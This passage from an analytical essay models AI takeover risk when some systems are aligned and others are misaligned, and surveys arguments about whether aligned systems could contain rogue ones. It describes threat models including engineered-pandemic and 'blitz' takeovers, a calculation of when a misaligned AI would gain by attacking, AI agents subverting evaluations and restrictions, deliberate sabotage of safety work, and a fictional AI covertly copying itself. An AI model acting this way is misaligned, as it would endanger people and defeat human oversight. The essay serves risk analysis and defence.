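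A practical model can be fairly coarse. It might classify mixed worlds by whether misaligned systems hold less than a tenth of the computing power, between a tenth and half, or more than half, and by whether the best aligned system is ahead of or behind the best misaligned one. That gives six kinds of mixed world, plus the two in which all systems are aligned or all are misaligned. The mix can change over time, so the weights have to refer to a stated period.

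### Damage as evidence about the defenders

In an argument that proceeds in stages, the weights also have to change from one stage to the next. This example has two possible worlds and two stages. The first stage is great damage, which stands in for Carlsmith's trillion dollars, and the second is permanent disempowerment.

| | Mixed world | Wholly misaligned world |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at the start | 60% | 40% |
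| Chance of great damage | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of disempowerment after damage | 10% | 60% |
| Risk in this world (product of the two chances) | 2% | 48% |

Averaging the two risks gives 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.204, so the correct answer is 20.4%.

Now suppose someone calculates the risk stage by stage without treating the two worlds separately. She first calculates the chance of great damage as 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44. For the last stage, she averages the two chances of disempowerment with the original 60/40 weights, which gives 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.30. Her total is 0.44 × 0.30 = 0.132, which is about a third too low.

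Her mistake is in the weights. Great damage is four times as likely in the wholly misaligned world, so once it has happened, that world has become more probable. Bayes' rule gives the new weights:

P(*c* | damage) = P(*c*) × P(damage | *c*) / P(damage)

Given damage, the probability of the mixed world is 0.12/0.44, or 27%, and that of the wholly misaligned world is 73%. The chance of disempowerment after damage is then about 46%, and multiplying that by 0.44 brings the total back to 20.4%. The missing 7.2 percentage points are the covariance across the two worlds between the chance of damage and the chance of disempowerment after damage, which the MTAIR model sets to zero.

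Forecasters make this mistake outside AI too. The Arbital entry *Multiple stage fallacy* describes how the statistician Nate Silver wrote in August 2015 that Donald Trump had to pass six stages to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance at 75%.

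Uncertainty about Trump's strength as a candidate could produce most of that gap. Suppose there was a 20% chance at the start that he was strong, with a 90% chance of passing each of the six stages, and an 80% chance that he was weak, with a 40% chance at each stage. His chance of passing the first stage is then exactly 50%, as Silver thought. But after four victories he is probably strong, and his chance of passing the last two stages is 72%. At the start, his chance of winning the nomination is 11%, compared with the 1.6% we get by multiplying six 50% chances together. In a takeover model, the mix of aligned and misaligned systems plays the same role as Trump's strength does here.

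Carlsmith warns that people may find it hard to imagine updating on the truth of earlier premises, and may therefore treat the premises as less correlated than they are. One remedy is to skip the intermediate stage and estimate the risk in each world directly (the 2% and 48% in the table), in which case the original weights are correct. But Carlsmith also points out that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to happen, so it is probably better to keep the stages and work through them separately for each composition.

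Reusing the old weights can also make the estimate too high. Fights between opposing AI systems might be the most destructive events, while a world of wholly misaligned systems might stay calm because nothing would resist them. If the two chances of damage in the table are swapped, the correct total is 9.6%, but reusing the old weights gives 16.8%. Neither figure would include takeovers that never cause great damage, which might be the main danger in a wholly misaligned world.

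### Correlated failures can raise or lower the risk

The weights in the last example were arbitrary. With several developers, the weights depend on how often failures occur together. In the next example, four developers of equal size each have a 50% chance of producing a misaligned system. The table shows two opposing views of how takeover risk grows with the number of misaligned systems, and three ways of assigning the weights.

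| Number of misaligned systems | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover risk if defence works | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Takeover risk if one misaligned system nearly suffices | 0% | 60% | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| Weight if failures are independent | 6.25% | 25% | 37.5% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Weight under a uniform beta-binomial | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Weight if failures are perfectly correlated | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

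The beta-binomial distribution is a convenient way to represent partial correlation. It treats the difficulty of alignment as an unknown that all the developers share. Nature first picks a failure probability *p* from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. Each developer then fails independently with probability *p*. The chance that exactly *k* of *n* developers fail is

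P(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) × B(*k* + α, *n* − *k* + β) / B(α, β)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* developers out of *n*, and B is the beta function. The correlation between any two developers is 1/(α + β + 1). When α and β are both 1, every value of *p* is equally likely, the correlation is one third, and each number of failures from zero to four has the same probability. One developer's failure then says something about the rest. The chance that any given developer fails starts at 50%, but it rises to 67% if one other has failed, 75% if two have, and 80% if all three have.

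Nicola and Goyal (1990) proposed this distribution in *Modeling of correlated failures and community error recovery in multiversion software* for a similar problem, in which several programs written for the same task fail together. Uncertainty about a difficulty that all the programs face is enough to correlate their failures, even if neither the programs nor their developers influence one another.

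Multiplying the weights by the risks and adding up gives these totals:

| | Independent | Uniform beta-binomial | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence works | 29% | 33% | 40% |
| One misaligned system nearly suffices | 65% | 57% | 40% |

Correlation doesn't change the expected number of misaligned systems, which is two out of four in every column. It makes mixed worlds, where some systems are aligned and some are not, less likely, and makes it more likely that all four are aligned or all four are misaligned. This raises the total risk if mixed worlds are fairly safe and lowers it if they are dangerous. If defence works, a world with two misaligned systems carries a 25% risk, which is lower than the 40% average risk from an even chance of none (0%) or four (80%), so correlation raises the total. If one misaligned system is nearly enough for a takeover, the world with two carries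 a 70% risk, and correlation lowers the total because it makes it more likely that no system is misaligned.

The effect of correlation depends on the curvature of the risk. When defence works, the first to fourth misaligned systems add 10, 15, 25 and 30 percentage points. These steps get larger, so the curve is convex, and a wider spread in the number of failures raises the average risk. On the opposing view, the steps are 60, 10, 5 and 5 points, so the curve is concave and a wider spread lowers the average. If each misaligned system added 20 points, correlation would make no difference and the total would be 40% in every column.

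Correlation between failures raises takeover risk if aligned systems can contain the others, but lowers it if a single failure would probably be fatal, because it leaves fewer separate chances to fail. Correlation also changes how much the dispute over whether defence works affects the estimate. The dispute moves the estimate by about 36 points when failures are independent, but not at all when they are perfectly correlated, because the systems are then either all aligned or all misaligned.

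Assuming independence can make a large number of developers look reassuring. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) includes a simple model in which each AI agent's goals are an independent, imperfect attempt to match the user's. Any single agent may be badly aligned, but the errors cancel, so with enough agents the average of their goals comes close to what the user wants. If the errors share a component, that component never cancels. When every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of *k* of them has a variance equal to a single agent's variance times

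ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*

With a hundred uncorrelated agents, the variance of the average is 1% of a single agent's variance. With a correlation of one third, it is 34%, and adding a thousand more agents would barely reduce it. A good average is also less reassuring about takeover than about advice, because a user can combine advice from many systems and ignore outliers, but a system trying to seize power can act on its own.

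### Asking experts about scenarios

The most direct way to get weights is to ask experts. Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol, a variant of the Delphi method in which experts estimate separately, discuss one another's answers, and then revise their own. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range for each quantity. The researchers fit a distribution to these answers and sample from it many thousands of times to see how the uncertainties combine.

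To apply this to mixed worlds, researchers could describe each composition as a short scenario and ask how likely it is, and how likely a takeover would be if it came about. It might help to put the two questions to different people. Researchers who train models may be able to judge well which developers are likely to succeed at alignment, but security specialists probably know more about whether three aligned systems could stop a misaligned one.

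Each run of the simulation should draw a composition once and use it at every later stage. Drawing a new composition for the last stage repeats the careless forecaster's mistake in the damage example, and the simulation will then give 13% instead of 20%, however many times it runs. Murray and colleagues make a related criticism of safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe to use), in which simple ways of combining confidence often assume that the parts of the argument are independent.

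### Borrowing from reliability engineering

Engineers have spent decades on a similar problem. A plant may install a spare pump, but the spare is of little use if whatever stops the first pump also stops the second. The basic tool is the beta-factor model, which assumes that a common cause disables every component in the group at once and neglects the chance of several independent failures (*Beta Factor Model*, a page in a PTC software manual). Two pumps that each fail once in a thousand demands would fail together once in a million if their failures were independent. If a tenth of each pump's failures came from a shared cause, the pumps would fail together about once in ten thousand demands.

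Ignoring multiple independent failures is reasonable for reliable pumps but not for alignment, where the chance of failure may be large and the dispute is over worlds with two or three misaligned systems out of four. A modified version of the model can include these failures. With probability 25%, a shared cause makes all four systems misaligned. Otherwise, each fails independently with probability one third. Every developer still has a 50% chance of failure, and the correlation between any two is one third, the same as in the uniform beta-binomial. The total risk is 33% if defence works and 60% if one misaligned system is nearly enough for takeover, compared with 33% and 57% before.

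The shared cause could instead be a success, such as a training method that every developer adopts. If that method has a 25% chance of making all four systems aligned, and each system otherwise fails with probability two thirds, the totals are 33% and 54%. So the totals in these examples depend mostly on the correlation between pairs of developers. But an analyst who expects one misaligned system to be nearly enough should also consider whether developers are more likely to fail together or to succeed together.

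A more detailed tool is the alpha-factor model, which estimates the pattern of shared failures from records. In a group of *m* components, *n*ₖ is the number of recorded events in which exactly *k* of them failed from the same cause, and

αₖ = *n*ₖ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₘ)

If two events out of a hundred disabled exactly two pumps, α₂ is 2%. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version for nuclear plants that calculates a separate set of factors for each type of cause. For one class of pump failures, α₂ is about 1.1% over all causes but 3.5% when the cause is environmental, such as heat or vibration. AI researchers could likewise sort alignment failures by kind of flaw and estimate how many developers each kind tends to affect.

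Researchers would need far more data than exists to calculate takeover risk. Even nuclear engineers are running short of data on common-cause events, in which several components fail for the same reason. The database that Ma and colleagues use recorded about 33 such events a year between 1997 and 2001 but only about three a year between 2017 and 2020, and they expect estimation to keep getting harder. Nobody has any records of AI takeovers. Researchers can count smaller failures, such as a model hiding that it broke a rule, but those may spread between developers differently from the failures that matter most.

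The nuclear data come from individual reactor units, and some engineers worry that they overstate the risk when applied to equipment in different units, where the links are probably weaker. Similarly, how often flaws recur in one company's successive models is weak evidence of how often two rival companies' models share a flaw. Most common-cause failure models also treat components as interchangeable, an assumption that doesn't fit four developers of very different sizes.

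Software written by separate teams is a closer comparison than pumps. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews the practice of having several teams write their own version of a safety-critical program, so that one version can cover for another's errors. It finds clear evidence that this gives some gain over a single version, but concludes that the versions cannot be assumed to fail independently and that the amount of dependence is hard to assess.

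Their account of how software fails suggests one reason. A program with a bug fails every time it meets certain situations and never in others. Two versions therefore fail together if some of the same situations make both fail, and the rate of joint failure depends on how often those situations come up. Systems that seem to fail independently in ordinary use could still fail together in an unusual situation that is difficult for all of them. A real opportunity to seize power might be such a situation, and then a correlation measured on everyday misbehaviour would be too low for estimating takeover risk.

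### Conditional forecasting trees

Forecasters have tried to find out which events would change people's minds about AI risk, and the same method could supply weights. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions). Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would raise or lower it and gave the new probability for each. The answers form a tree in which each branch has its own forecast. The researchers turned the suggested events into 75 questions with precise criteria and asked eight superforecasters to answer them.

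The questions were ranked by value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change her forecast, given how likely she thinks each answer is. A question about an event that would greatly change her forecast but almost certainly won't happen scores low. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Even so, the best question in the comparison, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response, would remove only about 6% of a superforecaster's uncertainty on average.

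One question that experts found especially informative is whether 2070 will arrive without a single aligned AGI, where "aligned" means that the system does well on the best available alignment tests and surveyed experts believe it is aligned. A "yes" would rule out mixed worlds, but a "no" would leave open whether only one system is aligned or all of them are, and a misaligned system that passed the tests and fooled the experts would count as aligned. Another such question is whether, by 2050, developers will have to try to disable or destroy an AI at a cost of more than $5 million after it seeks power. If an aligned AGI existed and such an incident also occurred, the world would very probably have been mixed at some point. A forecaster could therefore begin to estimate the probability of mixed worlds by estimating how likely the two are to occur together, rather than just multiplying their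 separate probabilities.

The study is too small to supply the weights. The eight superforecasters made some of their judgements in under a minute, and they were forecasting extinction, which is narrower than takeover. Nearly all the participants were either experts worried about AI or sceptical superforecasters. The experts seemed to put more value on questions about alignment, while the superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harms. The superforecasters may think the risk is low whatever the mix of systems, or they may doubt that anyone could tell which systems were aligned. A tree that included the probability of containment under each mix could distinguish these explanations. Writing and testing such questions takes a lot of work, which McCaslin and colleagues consider the main drawback of their method.

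### The objection from false precision

A sceptic could object that dividing the estimate by composition makes it worse. Carlsmith's single 40% for premise 5 was a guess, but readers could see that it was. Replacing it with eight compositions requires eight weights and eight containment probabilities, none of which anyone can measure, yet the result of 20.4% looks precise. The extra inputs also give a motivated analyst more numbers to adjust to get the answer he wants.

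Longer lists can bias honest people too. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a forum post, describes the opposite of the error that Soares attributes to Carlsmith. Someone who lists many separate routes to an outcome and slightly overestimates the probability of each will get a total that is too high. The averaging formula avoids the simplest form of this error because compositions exclude one another and their weights must sum to 100%. The total must therefore lie between the risks in the best and worst compositions, however many branches there are.

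People tend to spread probability evenly over whatever options they are shown, a habit psychologists call partition dependence. With four systems, an even spread over "all aligned", "mixed" and "all misaligned" gives mixed worlds a weight of one third, while an even spread over the number of misaligned systems, from zero to four, gives them three fifths. The uniform beta-binomial spreads probability evenly over that number, so there is no special reason to trust its 20% weights. Analysts can check for partition dependence by asking for the weights under two groupings and seeing whether the answers agree.

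The rest of the objection is weaker, because a single estimate for premise 5 depends on the same unknowns. Anyone who gives it 40% implicitly assumes something about how many aligned systems there will be and how much they would help. Leaving those guesses out of the model doesn't make them more accurate. Carlsmith similarly argues that showing one estimation method is prone to bias doesn't show that another is better. Reporting "about 20%" or, better, a range would avoid the false precision of 20.4%.

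With an explicit model, a forecaster can see which guesses affect the total risk most, which she can't see from the total alone. In the damage example, lowering the weight on mixed worlds from 60% to 50% raises the total from 20% to 25%. Doubling the chance of disempowerment after damage in mixed worlds, from 10% to 20%, raises it only to about 22%. Someone with these estimates would therefore learn more by studying whether several developers are likely to fail together than by studying how a mixed world would recover from a disaster.

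It also gives other people something to correct. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting*, a post on comparing people's views of the future, notes that fixing a flawed model is much easier than building one, and that a critic can keep someone else's structure and put in her own probabilities. The post adds that people who disagree often divide up the world differently. The formula still fits the view of Soares, who expects the first very capable system to determine the outcome and so might see little point in listing compositions. He would give nearly the same high risk to every composition in which that first system is misaligned, and he could then merge the branches that differ only in what the other developers have built without changing the total.

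A branch is worth splitting only if the analyst would give its parts clearly different risks and has some basis for estimating how likely each one is. By that standard, it makes sense to separate the case where a misaligned system has 5% of the computing power from the case where it has 50%, but probably not to separate 50% from 55%.

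## The view that aligned systems would contain misaligned ones

Anyone who expects containment has to explain what advantage the aligned systems would have. Yann LeCun, as Meta's chief AI scientist, thought it would be superior intelligence. In January 2024 he described the situation to TIME as "my good AI against your bad AI". He said that if an AI behaves badly, by accident or because someone designed it to, smarter and better-behaved AIs will take it down, as police and armies do with violent people.

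LeCun expects good AIs to be the norm because people set AIs' goals. He thinks intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that nobody would want to buy an AI that had one. He also expects good AIs to stay ahead, arguing that if companies publish their models, progress is as fast as possible and malicious people always trail behind.

The interviewer objected that police have a monopoly on the use of force, which nobody would have in a world of open AI models. LeCun replied that many Americans own powerful weapons even though the police keep the legal monopoly. But a company that publishes its best model gives it to attackers and defenders on the same day, which American police don't do with their best weapons. Any advantage for the defenders would then have to come from numbers, computing power or unpublished models.

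If good AIs do stay smarter, the containment probability is close to 100% for almost any mix of systems. LeCun's argument gives much less reason for confidence if D's system is as capable as those of A, B and C, or slightly more capable.

### Defence by a close second

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum, makes an argument that doesn't require the defenders to be ahead. It goes back to "My techno-optimism", a November 2023 essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin wants people to speed up technologies that favour defence, a policy he calls defensive acceleration. Wiblin and Harris (2024), in *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, list examples that range from vaccine platforms to the satellite network Starlink.

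*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) applies this idea to a takeover scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of the scenario's endings, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases in 2030, then triggers the diseases with a chemical spray. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers but leaves everyone else's defences roughly unchanged, even though it includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories and solar panels by 2030, the second-strongest can put air filters, germ-killing lamps and virus sensors in people's buildings.

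Buterin roughly estimates that better air quality might cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate notice of infection threefold, and stronger immune defences 1.5-fold. Together, these would give an 18-fold reduction. Someone with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so the measures would lower that number to between 0.7 and 1, too low for an outbreak to grow. But a disease designed to spread unnoticed would remove the threefold reduction, since people won't isolate if they don't know they are infected. If it were as contagious as measles, each case would still infect two or three others. Buterin therefore relies heavily on sensors that can detect the genetic sequences of unknown viruses.

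Buterin says these defences would also fail if the misaligned AI controlled local security forces, hacked every region's defences at once, or persuaded people not to defend themselves. He thinks whether it could control security forces depends on political choices in the next few years. He expects defenders to beat hackers eventually, because software developers can run the best AI bug-finders on their code before they release it. He wants people to have their own AI advisers to protect them from persuasion. An adviser might be able to expose a stronger AI's tricks even if it is slightly weaker. If time is short, politicians, civil servants and key company staff need such advisers most.

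Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, though he doesn't expect people to come through an AI-run biological war unharmed. Suppose the AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0, and its present position at *w*. It gains from attacking only if its chance of success is above *w*%. An AI that already gets most of what it wants might have *w* at 90 and need a better than 90% chance of winning. One that expects its developer to retrain it next month might have *w* at 5 and attack with a chance just above 5%. Deterrence therefore works best on misaligned systems that value their present position highly, and it doesn't protect against one that overestimates its chances.

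Buterin thinks containment could be likely even when the most capable system is misaligned, provided that others are close behind. He concedes that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. His argument also requires the second-strongest AI to be independent and willing to help. In the AI 2027 scenario, the best AIs are allied, so they could design bad sensors for the people relying on them. His reply is much weaker as a criticism of a scenario without capable aligned systems than as an argument about a world that already has them.

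### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a more abstract argument that doesn't depend on particular technologies. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, imagines that misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, while people and the AIs that serve them control 99%. The argument then has four steps:

1. Divide the 99% into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the misaligned AI.
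2. Assume that for any strategy the misaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, each group has a similar strategy that would gain it about as much.
3. By symmetry, all 100 parties expect the same final share of influence, which is 1% each.
4. The 99 groups together therefore expect to keep 99%.

Step 2 is the strategy-stealing assumption. If D's system makes money by trading and buys data centres with the profits, A's system can do the same for the people it serves. Those people may not yet know what they want in the long run, so Christiano specifies that the influence they gain must be flexible, meaning they can decide later how to use it. The assumption is plausible to the extent that money, computing power and factories are useful for almost any goal.

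The conclusion is only about expected shares. If the four developers have equal resources and only D's system is misaligned, the aligned side expects to keep 75% of the influence. That could mean a permanent division in which D's system keeps a quarter and no takeover happens, or a contest in which one side ends up with everything and D's system has a 25% chance of winning. So if a takeover requires nearly all the influence, the assumption guarantees a containment probability of only about 75%. The aligned side can improve on this by cooperating, because A, B and C together may be able to shut down D's system instead of competing with it separately.

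Equal strategies also preserve shares only if growth doesn't favour the largest system. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Buterin pointed out that exponential growth preserves the ratio between rival AIs, whereas faster-than-exponential growth widens it. Suppose each AI's growth is proportional to the square of its capability, and one starts at 1 and the other at 0.9. The follower is at about 4.7 when the leader reaches 10, and at only 8.3 when the leader reaches 100. A sudden breakthrough could have a similar effect. Under these conditions, a misaligned system with 30% of the world's resources could outgrow three aligned systems with 23% each, unless the three pooled their resources early.

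Christiano lists ways his assumption could fail, and the difficulty of alignment is a central one. If people can't make aligned AIs as capable as the misaligned ones, people will have most of the resources but won't be able to plan how to use them as well. The assumption could also fail because humans are fragile. A misaligned AI could threaten to release a disease that kills people but doesn't affect computers, and people might have no equivalent threat.

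Even when both sides have the same weapons, the side that has more to lose may give way. Suppose either side can launch an attack that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining the world for both. The misaligned system values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. People value their own victory at 3, the other side's victory at 2 because they would survive it, and ruin at 0. If nobody attacks, each side has a 50% chance of winning.

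People move first. If they wait, the misaligned system will attack, because attacking gives it 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and not attacking gives it 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to people, while attacking is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so they surrender to an opponent that is no stronger than they are. The symmetry argument fails here because it requires one side's loss to equal the other's gain, and in this game both can lose.

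People may also fail to use their resources well. In the discussion of his post, Christiano said he worried that they wouldn't understand or care about the long-term future, and that some might hand resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. People who spend on present comforts will have less influence later than an AI that saves everything. He suggested that this difference in patience might give misaligned systems only a one-time advantage, but that would still matter if the contest was close.

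An aligned AI's deference to people could also put it at a disadvantage. If it follows only plans that its users understand, it can't copy a strategy too subtle for them. Christiano replied that he has broader instructions in mind, such as telling the AI to acquire influence and make sure the user stays in control of it. The AI would follow what the user would want after careful reflection, including about what counts as staying in control. This makes copying more feasible but also requires people to trust plans they can't fully check, so an undetected flaw in the "aligned" AI would be more dangerous.

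### Containment that depends on a head start

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, thinks containment depends on how careful developers use their time. He hopes that cautious developers and governments will always have enough collective power to stop incautious ones from deploying misaligned AI, or to stop that AI from causing a catastrophe. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* describes safe actors joining forces until they outnumber unsafe ones and can slow or stop them.

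Suppose that A, a cautious developer, leads by between six months and two years. It first has to align and test its own system. It can then use the system to repair software, watch for dangerous projects, help other developers with alignment and demonstrate the risks to governments. If many people use safe systems, it will also be harder for a similarly capable misaligned one to make money and gain allies. A less careful developer may release something dangerous first if A waits too long, but A's own system may be misaligned if it moves too fast. Karnofsky finds this worrying even if safety adds only about 10% to a project's effort, because many developers would each have to choose to do the extra work.

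Some AIs might be useful defenders without being fully aligned. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky suggests that AIs with limited goals or abilities could patch security holes that dangerous systems would otherwise exploit. He also hopes for "checks and balances", in which AIs supervise and criticise one another, so that people stay safe even if they can't fully trust any single system. He thinks these hopes are much more realistic if developers are cautious than if they race.

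Under this version, even someone who thinks aligned defenders are very effective can arrive at a low probability of containment. Suppose there is a 60% chance that aligned systems arrive early enough and, if they do, a 50% chance that their owners put them to serious use for defence. Suppose also that containment works 90% of the time if both happen and 20% otherwise. The overall probability of containment is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 41%. Making the defence perfect would raise this only to 44%, while ensuring that owners used an early aligned system for defence would raise it to 62%.

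Karnofsky doesn't commit to a narrow estimate. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he gave roughly even odds that things would go well even if people stayed reckless. He also said that several responsible companies could have their AIs detect and counter rogue ones.

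In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith describes the defensive work in more detail. AIs could check that code is secure, monitor for rogue systems, detect manipulation and develop protection against biological weapons. They could also help people align more capable AIs, judge how dangerous a new system is, and agree to slow down when necessary. He thinks many small improvements by different people and AIs could together provide the same protection as Soares's single pivotal action.

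He describes a race between two feedback loops. In one, AIs help build more capable AIs. In the other, AIs that people can use safely help raise the level of capability that people can handle, the safe level. Suppose the safe level starts at four times the capability of the best AI and doubles every six months, while AI capability doubles every four. Capability passes the safe level after 24 months. If people move enough AI labour to safety for the safe level to double every five months, this happens after 40 months. If they also slow capability growth to a doubling every five months, capability never reaches the safe level.

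The best time for this work is what Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot", when AIs can radically improve safety but still can't disempower humanity, given the precautions in place. At this stage, people don't have to trust an AI's motives completely, which helps when nobody can tell which developer's system is misaligned. But misaligned systems could still deliberately do safety work badly while doing everything else properly. For example, if D's system inspected a power grid's software, it could leave a vulnerability to exploit later. People might also be unable to tell good safety work from bad. And a system capable enough to help might already be capable enough to take over.

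Carlsmith is unsure whether people will get to use such a period, and especially whether it will last long. AI may be able to speed up AI research well before it can do much for safety, and companies may not spend enough on the work. He also thinks people are right to be sceptical of a plan to race to the edge of disaster and then brake. His argument therefore supports a high probability of containment only if people do a lot of defensive work before any system becomes capable of takeover. An estimate based only on how many systems are aligned and how strong they are doesn't account for that work.

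### Catching rogue agents while they are weak

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan rely less on aligned AI. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) treated AI as a transformative technology like electricity or the internet, and rejected the idea that it is a separate, superintelligent species. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) revisits that position after the Hugging Face break-in, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents were trying to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other OpenAI agents had used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and some had attacked a software repository.

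They think these incidents support their "continuity hypothesis". The public learned of the agents' behaviour while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm, and reacted fiercely even though the damage was small. If this pattern continues, society will get warnings and have time to respond before any system can take over.

Kapoor and Narayanan also reject the idea that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself. They think people who believe this assume an endless list of ways such an agent could do harm, and they would rather identify specific dangers and defend against each one. They consider cyberattacks urgent because agents can carry them out autonomously, and they also want defences against biological and military risks. Their approach is close to Buterin's, but they put much of their emphasis on controlling agents inside AI companies. They expect extra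 spending on control to achieve more than extra spending on alignment, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

If they are right, the probability of containment depends more on how good security is than on how many systems are aligned. A world with three misaligned systems under good control could be safer than one with a single misaligned system under poor control. They are only cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with more capable agents, and they think AI might soon upset the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity.

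The recent incidents are evidence against the idea that the first rogue AI people notice would be nearly unstoppable. They are weaker evidence that dangerous agents will always be easy to notice, because clumsy agents are more likely to be caught. The news stories could have been the same even if a few other rogue agents were hiding well.

Kapoor and Narayanan say they made several mistakes in their original essay. They paid too little attention to the dangers of developing and testing models, as opposed to deploying them widely. They gave too little weight to how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how fast it could improve in particular areas such as cybersecurity. They were also too confident that companies would take basic precautions. That last mistake matters most for an estimate of containment, because early warnings and good defences make containment more likely only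 if companies act on the warnings and use the defences. Kapoor and Narayanan believe known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions.

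## The view that defence fails even when many systems are aligned

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for work on deep learning, doubts that good AIs would reliably beat bad ones even if they outnumbered them. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he responds to people who think everyone should have their own AGI because most people are good. He argues that an owner's good intentions don't guarantee a well-behaved AI, and that a few rogue AIs could win by choosing an attack that is hard to defend against. His main example is biological weapons. An attacker can develop a disease secretly and release it all at once, while defenders struggle to find a cure. Armies rarely use such weapons, mainly because the disease could spread to their own side, but an AI can't be infected.

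In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio still wants people to build defensive AIs and supports much more research on them, but he says he wouldn't trust them alone as a "silver bullet". He worries most that someone will find a better algorithm that suddenly makes one AI far more capable than all the others. There would then be no close second of the kind Buterin describes.

The FAQ also invites experts to estimate the risk from four probabilities. *P*_A is the chance that, within ten years, a midsize company could afford to build superhuman AI. *P*_B is the chance that somebody then deliberately gives such an AI a catastrophic goal, and *P*_C is the chance that somebody makes one autonomous and dangerously misaligned. *P*_D is the chance that existing defences prevent the catastrophe. The risk is approximately

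*P*_A × (1 − (1 − *P*_B)(1 − *P*_C)) × (1 − *P*_D)

With 60%, 50%, 50% and 80%, this gives 9%. Leaving out *P*_B, which covers misuse, gives 6%. But if thousands of companies could afford superhuman AI, at least one would almost certainly get alignment wrong, so *P*_C would be close to 100%. The estimate would then depend almost entirely on *P*_D. As Bengio points out in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, knowing how to build safe superintelligent AI doesn't stop someone else from building a dangerous one.

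### Slow accumulation and sudden attack

Otto and SammyDMartin describe two ways in which a misaligned AI might take over. In the slow version, a widely used system makes itself indispensable to companies, and perhaps to governments and armies, while hiding its aims. It gains control of factories and other physical resources, then disables human resistance in one coordinated strike, for example with engineered diseases or large numbers of robots.

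They call the sudden version a "blitz". The AI attacks from inside the laboratory or soon after escaping. It may be superhuman at hacking but only about as good as a person at long-term planning. It might attack power grids, banks and communications at the same time, blackmail people, and try to have known pathogens made. The chaos would help it survive, and it could then pay or force people to build robots for it. Buterin's deterrence would be weakest here, because an AI that expected its developer to replace it soon might attack despite poor odds.

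In a slow takeover, aligned systems may have years to act, but the attacker looks like one more useful system and may even be part of the defence. A blitz is obvious, but it could come before anyone has deployed aligned systems for defence. The attacker in a blitz would probably also be weaker, and a failed attempt would warn everyone, so misaligned systems that attack too early might be less dangerous than patient ones.

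Otto and SammyDMartin's own example of a slow takeover ends well. A fictional logistics AI called LogiCore-7 passes its safety tests, then copies itself into connected systems on the pretext of making them more reliable. Its developer's checks miss this, but outside security tools notice strange encrypted traffic, a separate monitor flags unusual use of computing power, and human operators disconnect the AI before it can do much. The defence succeeds because the outside monitors can detect what the original tests missed and the operators have the authority to act.

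### Defenders have to obey the law and respect owners

Real defenders may lack that authority. A misaligned AI can spread to any server it can hack and hire people with stolen money, while an aligned AI acts for people or companies that are liable for what it does. Otto and SammyDMartin compare five legal forms a defensive AI could take.

| Form | What it could do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Protect its clients from clear attacks | Few legal options outside its clients' servers |
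| Police | Stop an AI that breaks the law | Has to wait for a crime, and has no powers abroad |
| Army | Act in other countries | Has to follow the laws of war, and could start one |
| Security service | Operate secretly at home or abroad | Discovery could escalate a conflict |
| Sovereign, performing the functions of a state | Anything the constitution allows | May need a democratic mandate of its own |

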